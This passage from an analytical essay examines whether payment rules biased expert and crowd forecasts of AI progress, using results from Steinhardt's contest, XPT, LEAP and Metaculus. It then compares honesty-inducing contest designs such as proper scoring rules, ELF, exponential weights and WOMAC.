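| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An earlier contest rewarded people differently. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that typically pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payment was about $20 per question. The first year's results were:

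| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Low effort for $20 may not fully explain the misses, because a better-paid group also expected slower progress. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 at a high hourly rate to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group gave AI only about a one in four chance of beating the 2022 result of 50.3% by 2026. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the score had reached 69.6% by June 2023.

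The size of the 2022 miss was partly due to luck. A model called Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50%, and its developers released the result on the day the question resolved. If they had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The original forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, though, at 21%.

LEAP pays its panel a flat fee plus prizes for accuracy. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts had expected 90% or more even by 2030. Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the panel may not have been forecasting exactly the same problems. However, the revision is unlikely to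 account for a gap of more than three years.

The LEAP experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. Researchers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a much later median date, about 2054, for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. AI Impacts had paid respondents a flat fee in 2023.

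The LEAP question shows how a forecaster can be wrong about AI and still score well. Under the Clay Institute's two-year waiting period, a solution from September 2026 cannot count for the 2027 date. Todd, who sits on the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls this "woefully off". If that was his answer to LEAP's question, his Brier loss will be about 0.005. Someone who correctly foresaw the solution but overlooked the waiting period and reported 90% would have a loss of 0.81.

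Forecasters paid with a share of a prize pool, an hourly rate, accuracy prizes or a flat fee all underestimated AI progress. This is fairly good evidence that the payment rules were not the main cause. It is much weaker evidence about motives that every group shared, such as the fear of looking foolish.

### Misses in the other direction

If forecasters want to sound sober about AI, we should expect them to lower their forecasts of everything connected with it. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked 69 resolved questions from a cash-prize contest commissioned by Open Philanthropy. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no evidence of a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate.

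Forecasters trying to seem cautious would have had no reason to exaggerate the growth of computing power, so these results count against a general motive to play AI down. They are not decisive, because some questions had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions included the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Prieto mentions a July 2021 analysis that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, so the tendency to forecast slow progress may be fairly recent.

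The cash prizes did not produce unusually good forecasts. The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores 0. The questions may have been harder.

People who already expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. The 421 enthusiasts in the survey that Epoch AI describes made these forecasts for the end of 2025:

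| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about software repairs. Their largest error was underestimating revenue, which people who believe in AI should have been the least likely to do. They underestimated it partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure would have raised their forecast to only about $19 billion, which was still too low.

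Some respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought AI companies would not want to publish high hacking scores. Their forecast of the companies' incentives was honest but wrong.

Some forecasters expected too much even on FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks that most people underestimated. An early snapshot of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows 15 people with a median of 65.7% and a lower quartile of 52%, both well above the result. The sample is tiny and they had plenty of time to revise, but a strong pull towards caution on Metaculus ought to have affected them too.

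### Scattered forecasts and narrow ranges

Two of the four results in the first year of Steinhardt's contest fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. For well-calibrated forecasters, this would happen about 5% of the time if the four results were independent. It would happen at least 10% of the time if the results for MATH and MMLU, which both test language models, always fell inside or outside their ranges together. The narrow ranges are consistent with entrants gambling, but a limit on Hypermind's website could also explain them. The site restricted how wide a range people could enter, and at least one participant complained about this at the time.

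Individual errors in the XPT also seem to have been scattered. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so many of those errors must have cancelled out. Entrants who went to opposite extremes to win a prize would produce errors of this kind, but so would honest forecasters who misread a trend in different ways. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. However, the questions favored the algorithms, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

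The group figures can't settle the matter, because an average can be the same whether entrants are honest or gambling.

Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% for 2040, while another quarter gave one below 30%. Competition for forecasting prizes might widen such a gap, but the experts had also interpreted the phrase "substantially assist" differently.

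### How LEAP revised its forecasts in 2026

Herding should make forecasts slow to change, and LEAP is the best place to look for this because it asks the same people again. On the repeated question about AI's impact on society by 2040, 7 stands for a technology of the decade, 8 for a technology of the century and 9 for a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these averages for people who answered both times:

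| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The changes are small, and the superforecasters moved towards the experts, which cut the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. We would expect this if the superforecasters had seen the experts' published answers and wanted to be closer to them, but also if they were forecasting honestly and had more to learn because they had underestimated AI more than the experts had. Small changes can also be sensible, because a year of better benchmark scores is only weak evidence about society in 2040.

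Other answers in the same survey fit learning better than herding. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts on all four AI results. In this survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, and expected most of the panel to agree by 2047 that AGI exists, compared with 2050 for the experts. Superforecasters who only wanted to be near the experts would have had no reason to go past them.

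Even after these revisions, the panel underestimated the pace of progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. The rise from 1.5 hours was already most of the increase the median expert expected for the year.

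By then, AI progress had overtaken many of the earlier forecasts by Murphy and colleagues' panel. If herding was slowing the panel's updates, publishing each round's medians would have slowed them further. But a forecaster who honestly expects progress to return to its old pace after each jump would repeatedly make the same mistake, even without seeing anyone else's answer.

### Which groups leaned which way

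AI experts gave the four XPT results an average of 15 percentage points more than superforecasters did. They may have known more about AI, or they may have wanted their own field to look important. The tournament's climate questions help here, because experts in that field turned out to be too optimistic:

| Outcome in 2024 | Climate experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
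| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

AI and climate experts each expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate. This is the clearest directional difference between groups in the tournament. It fits the theory that people's stakes affect their forecasts, but it fits equally well with the idea that optimists choose to work on a technology and then report what they believe. Either way, the AI experts' better results on these four questions are only weak evidence that they would also be right about other questions, such as the risk of extinction. Across XPT as a whole, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks.

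Company leaders have the most at stake of any group in these comparisons, and they are the only group that Todd found too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18. An outside stake would be expected to bias forecasts in this direction. A public scoreboard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists five settled predictions, of which one came true and four gave dates that were too early. Those four include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its list will contain more exaggeration than a fair sample would.

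Forecasts that are too early can also miss by much less than forecasts that are too late. *2025 in AI predictions* gives the example of Aidan McLau, who put a 60% chance on a particular series of OpenAI models solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. AI solved one about nine months after his deadline. The median researcher's forecast in the AI Impacts survey was about 28 years too late. The gap between company leaders and other forecasters therefore comes more from the other forecasters' caution than from the leaders' exaggeration, at least for the past 18 months.

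### How far to trust Todd's scoring

Todd compared forecasts with outcomes up to October 2026. He used numbers from his March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030 and the formal forecasts he had made as a LEAP panellist, alongside those of the panel's experts, superforecasters and public. For example, he had forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average in each of the three groups, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He judges that three of his formal forecasts were within his stated range and two were much too slow.

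He chose the questions and scored the forecasts himself, and he admits the scoring was partly informal. He also has a stake in the result, because critics had accused his 2025 article of falling for company hype, and a finding that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred makes the article look good. In his favour, he counts his own forecasts among the failures.

The timing is a more serious problem, because Todd scored the forecasts in October and several were for the end of 2026. A forecast can prove too low before the deadline. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue did so when the figure reached $100 billion in July. But forecasts that are too high, as Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may be, can't be marked wrong until the year is over. Scoring early therefore makes forecasters as a group look more prone to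 underestimating progress than they are, although misses as large as the one on FrontierMath would still be misses at any scoring date.

His account of his mistakes is more useful than the scores, because none of the mistakes involves a wish to please anyone. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or slow to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who assumes it gains two points a year will predict 10% three years later, while one who assumes it doubles each year will predict 32%.

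### One surprise counted many times

Todd's first mistake shows how a single uncertainty can make every forecast wrong in the same direction. Suppose an honest forecaster thinks a benchmark score is equally likely to rise by 10 points a year or by 30, and reports the average, 20. She will be 10 points too low if progress is fast and 10 points too high if it is slow. If the same pace drives twenty benchmarks, she will miss in the same direction on all twenty. Those misses don't prove that she is biased, because they are closer to one observation than to twenty.

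If the four XPT results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 500 by the experts' probabilities and one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Surprises that unlikely would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the forecasts. But if all four results depended entirely on the pace of AI progress, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts could then have been honest, well calibrated and moderately unlucky.

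Repeated errors in the same direction make bad luck a less plausible explanation. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in Steinhardt's contest in 2021, in XPT in 2022 and on LEAP's FrontierMath question in 2025. If the direction of each error had been a coin toss, the chance of three underestimates would be one in eight. This figure slightly overstates the evidence against bad luck, because people are more likely to write about contests with surprising results.

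None of these comparisons had a control group, such as a randomly chosen half of the forecasters who were paid differently. Steinhardt's contest, XPT and LEAP differed in their forecasters, dates and questions as well as their pay.

Steinhardt's account shows how hard it is to learn about incentives from resolved forecasts. In 2022, his impression, mostly from informal conversations, was that AI researchers expected even slower progress than the paid forecasters did. When he compared forecasts again in 2023, he ranked XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters, and both above Hypermind's crowd. He suggested that the experts had done better partly because they were now writing down numbers and could earn a little money for accuracy, rather than talking informally. That would be a case of incentives improving forecasts. But he also pointed out that experts who choose to enter a tournament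 may already be better forecasters. Some may also simply have seen Minerva's result in time. The superforecasters had missed that result, which had already raised the MATH score to 50%, so their first forecasts for the 2024 score put 95% of the probability below 55%.

When insiders abstain, the effect on forecasts would look exactly like honest error in all of these comparisons. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and XPT said in a comment on Steinhardt's article that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. Insiders usually know about better results than the published ones, so when they stay silent the remaining forecasts underestimate progress, whatever the organiser pays. But as with the LEAP panellists who skip questions, a few abstentions barely move a median, so they cannot account for a forecast of 12.7% when the result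 was 50.3%.

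## Contest and payment designs that reward honest reports

An organiser can pay every forecaster for accuracy instead of having them compete for a prize. Suppose she has $50,000 for a contest with 100 entrants and 50 questions. She can offer each entrant $10 × (1 − Brier score) on every question. Entrants who care only about their average pay then do best by reporting what they believe, and they gain nothing by exaggerating to pass a rival. They also lose no money by sharing evidence, so Dora could post her comment about the regulatory filing.

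Direct payment spreads the budget so thinly that Jonas would earn 90 cents for his hour of reading. An entrant who reports 50% on everything collects $375 of a possible $500, so most of the money pays for no information. The organiser also can't know her bill in advance. If all 50 questions depend on the pace of AI progress and everyone reports 90%, she pays $49,500 if progress is fast and $9,500 if it is slow.

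### Paying in lottery tickets

Direct payment leaves a cautious forecaster with a reason to shade her reports towards 50%. The organiser can remove that reason by rewarding accuracy with a higher chance of a fixed prize instead of more money. In Hossain and Okui's (2013) *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the organiser draws a random number and pays the prize if the forecaster's error is smaller than that number. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error is the squared error, the chance of the prize is 1 − Brier score.

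When a forecaster's score sets her chance of winning a prize, one who believes 0.7 has a 79% chance if she reports 0.7 and a 75% chance if she reports 0.5. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, risk aversion gives her no reason to prefer the lower chance. For a set of questions, the organiser should average the scores and hold one draw. With a separate draw and prize for each question, the forecaster's total winnings could take more than two values, so her attitude to risk would matter again.

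Paying in lottery tickets rewards honest reports only if the event being forecast doesn't change what the prize is worth to the forecaster. The engineer whose shares pay $200 if her company releases a model believed the chance of release was 50%, but under direct payment she did best to report about 37%. On the same assumptions, she does best to report 24% when paid in lottery tickets for a $100 prize, because the prize is worth much more to her if the shares pay nothing.

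Experiments have produced mixed results on how well people respond to payment in lottery tickets. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probability with tickets than under ordinary quadratic payment. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that when they explained the incentives fully, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. People were most truthful when the researchers gave them no figures on the incentives.

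In a later version of the work, Danz and colleagues let people choose directly among the payment options, and most did not pick the one that was best in theory. In the example above, a report of 0.5 gives a 75% chance of the prize whatever happens, while the honest 0.7 gives 91% or 51%, depending on the outcome. Some people may have focused on the 51% and missed that the honest report is better overall. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the laboratory data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the centre.

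An organiser who uses lottery tickets would therefore do well to tell panellists that honest reports give them the best chance of winning, without explaining the formula. Withholding the formula may be harder with AI researchers, who are likely to ask for it.

### Sharing a fixed pot

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) presents a payment rule that makes the organizer's total bill predictable. Each forecaster receives her own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero.

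Anna believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and Ben believes 0.9. Each is scored by 1 − (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the lower scorer pays the other $100 times the difference in their scores. If both report their beliefs and the event happens, Anna scores 0.96 and Ben 0.99, so she pays him $3. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.36 and he scores 0.19, so he pays her $17. Each expects to gain $1 given their own belief, and Anna still maximizes her expected gain by reporting 0.8.

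People may refuse to join a scheme in which they can lose money. The organiser can add a fixed subsidy, which Kilgour and Gerchak allow for. With a subsidy of $100 each, every payment in the example would lie between $0 and $200, and the total payout would always be $100 per person. Kilgour and Gerchak suggest using the rule for surveys with fixed budgets. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* shows that the contest can also be understood as a set of bets, in which each forecaster stakes money in a fixed-odds market to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth.

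Metaculus' Peer score has the same form with logarithmic scores, apart from a constant factor. Under both rules, therefore, honest reports give the best expected score, but Dora does better if she keeps quiet.

Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed the opposite approach in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. Their "joint scoring rules" have forecasters share the business, to encourage cooperation, and are still strictly proper. A simple scheme along these lines would pay each of the ten forecasters in Dora's group $100 × the group's average score. Dora would expect $82.90 if she kept the filing to herself and $91 if she posted it. But forecasters would have less reason to put in effort, because each person's own score would make up only a tenth of their pay, so Jonas's hour would earn him 90 cents instead of $9.

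According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), the Good Judgment Project put superforecasters in teams whose members could share information, and rewarded them with both team and individual scores.

### One prize, drawn by lottery

An organiser who wants a single large prize can keep it and still reward honesty, if she escapes the impossibility theorem by letting chance help to choose the winner. The design that Witkowski and colleagues propose, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), turns the competitive score into a probability of winning. With *n* forecasters,

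chance that forecaster *i* wins = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*i*'s score − average score of the others)

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their performance. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no chance can be negative, and the chances always add up to 1.

If Anna reports her true belief of 0.8 and Ben reports 0.9, her chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/2 × (0.96 − 0.99) = 48.5% if the event happens and 1/2 + 1/2 × (0.36 − 0.19) = 58.5% if it doesn't. She therefore expects to win 0.8 × 48.5% + 0.2 × 58.5% = 50.5% of the time. If she reports 0.95 instead, her chances in those two cases become 50.4% and 45.4%, and she expects to win 49.4% of the time. In the ordinary contest, reporting more than Ben raised her chance from 20% to 80%.

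Because the formula subtracts the others' scores, Anna does best to report honestly, even if she thinks Ben knows more than she does. Under the more obvious method of giving each forecaster her share of the total score, she would do best to report about 0.72 instead of her true belief. She and Ben score 1.95 between them if the event happens but only 0.55 if it doesn't, so an extra point is a much larger share of the total when the event doesn't happen.

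With several questions, the organiser averages these chances over all of them, which is equivalent to picking one question at random and running the lottery on it alone. Honest reporting is the best strategy however closely the questions are linked. In the earlier contest with ten linked questions, an entrant who reported 0.29 instead of 0.3 raised her chance of winning from 1% to 70%. Under this lottery, the same report would lower her chance by one in a million.

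ELF is poor at identifying the best forecaster, though. No entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, which is 2% in a field of 100, however many questions the organiser asks. If one entrant always knows the true probability and the other 99 miss it by 0.3, she wins 1.09% of the time. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honesty picks the better one more often than ELF does. They also prove that no such contest can reliably favour the forecaster who is better by the logarithmic score, so an organiser who cares about the difference between 0.1% and 1% can't make the draw reflect it.

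ELF also gives forecasters no more reason to work than direct payment does. With a $50,000 prize, 100 entrants and 50 questions, Jonas's reading raises his chance of winning by 0.0018 percentage points, which is worth an expected 90 cents. Forecasters have the same incentives as under direct payment, but the organiser can advertise a $50,000 prize.

### A lottery for every question

Witkowski and colleagues' other design, I-ELF, is better at finding good forecasters. The organiser runs a separate ELF lottery on each question, using arithmetic simple enough for a spreadsheet, and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Better forecasters win slightly more lotteries, so the best one's chance of the prize approaches 100% as the organiser adds independent questions. She can also rank everyone by lotteries won and give several prizes. She must wait until all the forecasts are in before holding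 any draw.

This design requires a very large number of questions. Suppose one of 100 entrants forecasts every question perfectly and the other 99 are always completely wrong. The perfect forecaster wins each lottery only 2% of the time. Over 100 questions she expects two wins and each of the others expects about one, but some of the 99 will almost certainly have three or more, so she takes the prize less than 10% of the time.

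Honesty is also guaranteed to be best only if information about one question is no help in predicting the others, which is rarely true of AI questions. Suppose Anna and Ben compete on 101 questions that will all have the same answer, and Ben reports 0.9 on every one. If Anna honestly reports 0.8, she wins 58.5% of the lotteries when the answers are no, which gives her the prize 96% of the time. When the answers are yes, she wins 48.5% of the lotteries and takes the prize 38% of the time. If she instead reports about 0.85, she wins fewer lotteries when the answers are no, where she has wins to spare, and more when they are yes, where she has too few. This raises her overall chance of the prize from 49.7% to 52.2%, a much smaller gain than misreporting brings in the ordinary contest.

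### Letting better scores count for more

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, borrowed a method from machine learning, where programs use it to choose among sources of advice. The organiser adds up each entrant's scores and draws the winner with probabilities proportional to

exp(*η* × total score)

where *η* is a number she chooses. If *η* is close to 0, the contest is a plain raffle. If it is large, the highest total nearly always wins, as in an ordinary contest.

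A small *η* makes entrants nearly honest, because each question then changes an entrant's chance of winning only slightly and almost in proportion to her score on it. Frongillo and colleagues prove that with independent questions and *η* below 1/4, an entrant's best report is always within 4*η* of her belief, whatever her rivals do. They show that adding random noise to each entrant's total score and choosing the highest has a similar effect, and this method may be easier to explain to entrants.

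Choosing *η* involves a trade-off. The table below assumes 100 entrants, 300 questions, and a best forecaster who beats each of the others by 0.03 per question. The two middle columns give the best report for someone who believes the probability is 0.8 when everyone else reports 0.5.

| *η* | Guaranteed limit on misreporting | Best report, independent questions | Best report, ten linked questions | Best forecaster's chance of winning |
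|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 5.8% |

The guaranteed limit on misreporting covers the worst case, and actual misreporting on independent questions is far smaller. But even at the highest setting, the best forecaster usually loses, and ten linked questions lead a forecaster who believes 0.8 to report 0.96.

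Frongillo and colleagues offer proofs and no simulations. They tightened the analysis of I-ELF, which they call ELF, and showed that the number of questions it needs grows a little faster than the number of entrants. Under their own method, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no questions. With that many entrants, the proofs guarantee a 95% chance that the winner's average squared error is within 0.1 of the best entrant's if there are about 2.3 million questions under I-ELF, 196,000 under the exponential method, or 1,800 in an ordinary contest where everyone is honest. These are upper bounds, so fewer questions may well be enough, but the gap between the last two figures suggests that guaranteeing near-honesty requires many more questions.

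### When the questions are linked

When all the questions resolve the same way, no contest can find the best forecaster. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem remains even when the answers differ. Suppose a hidden cause sets the probability of every event to either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal chances. A forecaster who doesn't know which it is should report 1/2 throughout. If one rival reports 1/4 on every event and another reports 3/4, one of them will always look better than her.

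They then ask how closely linked the questions can be for the exponential method to work. Each question can be closely tied to a small block of others, as long as everything outside the block shifts its probability only slightly. Their example is an American election, in which districts in the same state move together and the national mood moves all of them a little. With blocks of *b* questions, the method still finds a nearly best forecaster but needs about *b*² times as many questions, so blocks of ten require about a hundred times as many.

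Thresholds on the same AI benchmark would be like districts in one state, and the general pace of AI progress would be like the national mood. The guarantee fails if the general pace matters a lot, as it does in the example with the hidden cause. An organiser could preserve the guarantee by mixing AI questions with many on unrelated subjects, but the contest would then reward general forecasting skill as much as knowledge of AI.

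### Scoring against the best of the crowd

All these lotteries add chance to a contest in which luck already plays a large part. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, try to take luck out. The name stands for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd". Their method compares each forecast with an estimate of the true probability instead of with the outcome:

1. Take one forecaster and one question, and set both aside.
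2. Find the other forecasters who did best on the remaining questions, for example the top 5%.
3. Average their forecasts on the question set aside. This is the reference.
4. Score the forecaster by the squared distance between her forecast and the reference.
5. Repeat for every forecaster and question. The lowest total wins.

Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. A good forecaster who reported 6% has a Brier loss of 0.88, while someone who reported 50% without thinking loses only 0.25. WOMAC instead scores reports against the average forecast of their best peers. If that average was 4%, the losses are 0.0004 and 0.21, so the good forecaster scores better.

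The theory behind WOMAC concerns an ideal contest in which the organiser knows the true probabilities. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this contest if the questions are independent and forecasters' errors follow a suitable pattern, such as a bell curve. They have no such proof for WOMAC itself, where the reference is only an estimate. The impossibility theorem also still applies, because WOMAC uses no randomness.

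Tests of WOMAC used two sets of old forecasts, one from 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest and one from 304 active participants in an IARPA competition, covering 58 questions. The tests scored everyone on random samples of 5 to 40 questions and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on ten others. In both sets, WOMAC scores predicted it substantially better than ordinary scores did. Restricting the contest to 100 forecasters made little difference, and neither did the exact share of top peers. This is good evidence that WOMAC can measure skill with fewer questions, but it doesn't show whether people would report honestly under WOMAC, because nobody in either contest was trying to win by its rules.

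Links between AI questions would defeat the attempt to remove luck. Suppose 80 people give each of ten linked questions a 25% chance and 20 people give each a 90% chance. If progress turns out to be fast, the best 5% of forecasters on any nine questions all come from the 20 who said 90%, so the reference for the tenth is 90%. If progress is slow, the reference is 25%. Either way, the same camp wins as under ordinary scoring. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest treating each cluster of related questions separately, but this doesn't help when the whole contest is one cluster.

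WOMAC can also penalise forecasters for reporting private information. Dora believes 90% because of the filing, while her best-performing peers, who haven't read it, say 60%. She loses 0.09 if she honestly reports 90% and nothing if she reports 60%. Srinivasan and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to try to guess one another's forecasts, because the method selects peers by their accuracy on real outcomes. This selection guards against careless peers, but well-informed peers may still lack a crucial fact.

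The calculation never uses the outcome of the question being scored, which may be an advantage. An organiser could choose the top peers by their results on resolved questions, then score a forecast about 2040 immediately. This would be a form of intersubjective scoring, with the weaknesses described earlier, but the reference would come from people with a proven record.

### Flat fees, anonymity and more prizes

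A flat fee removes every distortion that payment could cause, and it works as well for questions about 2100 as for questions about next month. But it gives people no reason to think hard. It is unclear whether paying for accuracy does much better. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who compared simple unpaid questions with the lottery-ticket rule and another elaborate method. The elaborate methods did not always produce better data. However, researchers in such experiments give participants the facts they need, so these experiments don't test whether payment would persuade a forecaster to read for an hour.

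Anonymous forecasters have no audience to impress, but they also lose the public recognition that many of them care about most. A compromise is to publish each person's scores under their name while keeping the forecasts private. Greta, who shaded her forecast towards the consensus to look well informed, would then have to be accurate to get credit. But ranking those scores publicly brings back the reasons to gamble.

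Adding more prizes of equal value doesn't solve the problem either. In the contest with ten linked questions and 100 people who all believe 30%, ten prizes split the reports 70/30 between 0 and 1, just as a single prize does, and everyone has a 10% chance of winning. With 50 prizes, entrants stop gambling and all report 0, the likelier answer, so the average report falls from 30% to 0. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, while anyone who reported anything else would win only if progress were fast, which is 30% likely. Giving prizes to many entrants helps only if the money rises steadily with the score, so that no single place matters much.

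### The designs compared

| Design | Is honesty the best strategy? | Chance of picking the best forecaster | Linked questions | Questions about 2040 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total wins | No | Good with many independent questions, weaker in a large field | Entrants go to extremes | Long wait | Distorted reports |
| Direct payment | Yes, if risk-neutral | Picks no winner | Still honest, but the bill swings | Long wait | Tiny rewards |
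| Lottery tickets | Yes in theory, but many people shade towards 50% | Picks no winner | Still honest, with one draw | Long wait | Hard to understand |
| Competitive score | Yes, if risk-neutral | Picks no winner | Still honest | Long wait | Discourages sharing |
| ELF | Yes | At most 2/*n* | Still honest | Long wait | Close to a raffle |
| I-ELF | Yes, if questions are independent | Approaches 100%, very slowly | Guarantee fails | Long wait | Huge number of questions |
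| Exponential weights | Nearly, if *η* is small | Approaches 100%, faster than I-ELF in large fields | Tolerates small blocks | Long wait | Many questions |
| WOMAC | Not proved | Better than raw scores in two datasets | Probably fails | Possible in principle | Can penalise private information |
| Flat fee | No reason to lie | Picks no winner | No effect | Works | Little reason for effort |

### What organisers use

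As far as Srinivasan and colleagues knew in 2025, nobody had used ELF or the exponential method in a significant competition. The AI contests and panels described earlier use only simpler designs. Hypermind pays under a proper scoring rule, Metaculus uses a squared competitive score, and LEAP and AI Impacts pay flat fees, with accuracy prizes added at LEAP.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the neglect of these lotteries partly to their randomness, since organisers want the same forecasts to produce the same winner every time. If a draw gives $50,000 to a mediocre entrant, it is hard to defend the result to the entrant with the best score. Strong forecasters may also stay away if they think skill barely improves their chances. Organisers like a single prize because it brings publicity and keeps administrative costs low, but this doesn't explain why they avoid the lotteries, because ELF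 and I-ELF also award a single prize.

Ordinary contests also appear to identify skilled forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues studied IARPA's tournament of 2011 to 2015. In its final season, small groups of superforecasters made more accurate forecasts than groups of other participants three times their size. When the top earners in a prediction market moved to a contest scored by the Brier rule, they did about as well as people chosen for their Brier scores. Selecting people by top score therefore works when thousands of people answer hundreds of questions on varied subjects. An AI contest with 50 questions that mostly depend on one trend is a much weaker test of skill.

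WOMAC would be the easiest of the new designs to try, because organisers can apply it to forecasts they already have. Testing it on LEAP's resolved questions would show whether its advantage holds for forecasts about AI.
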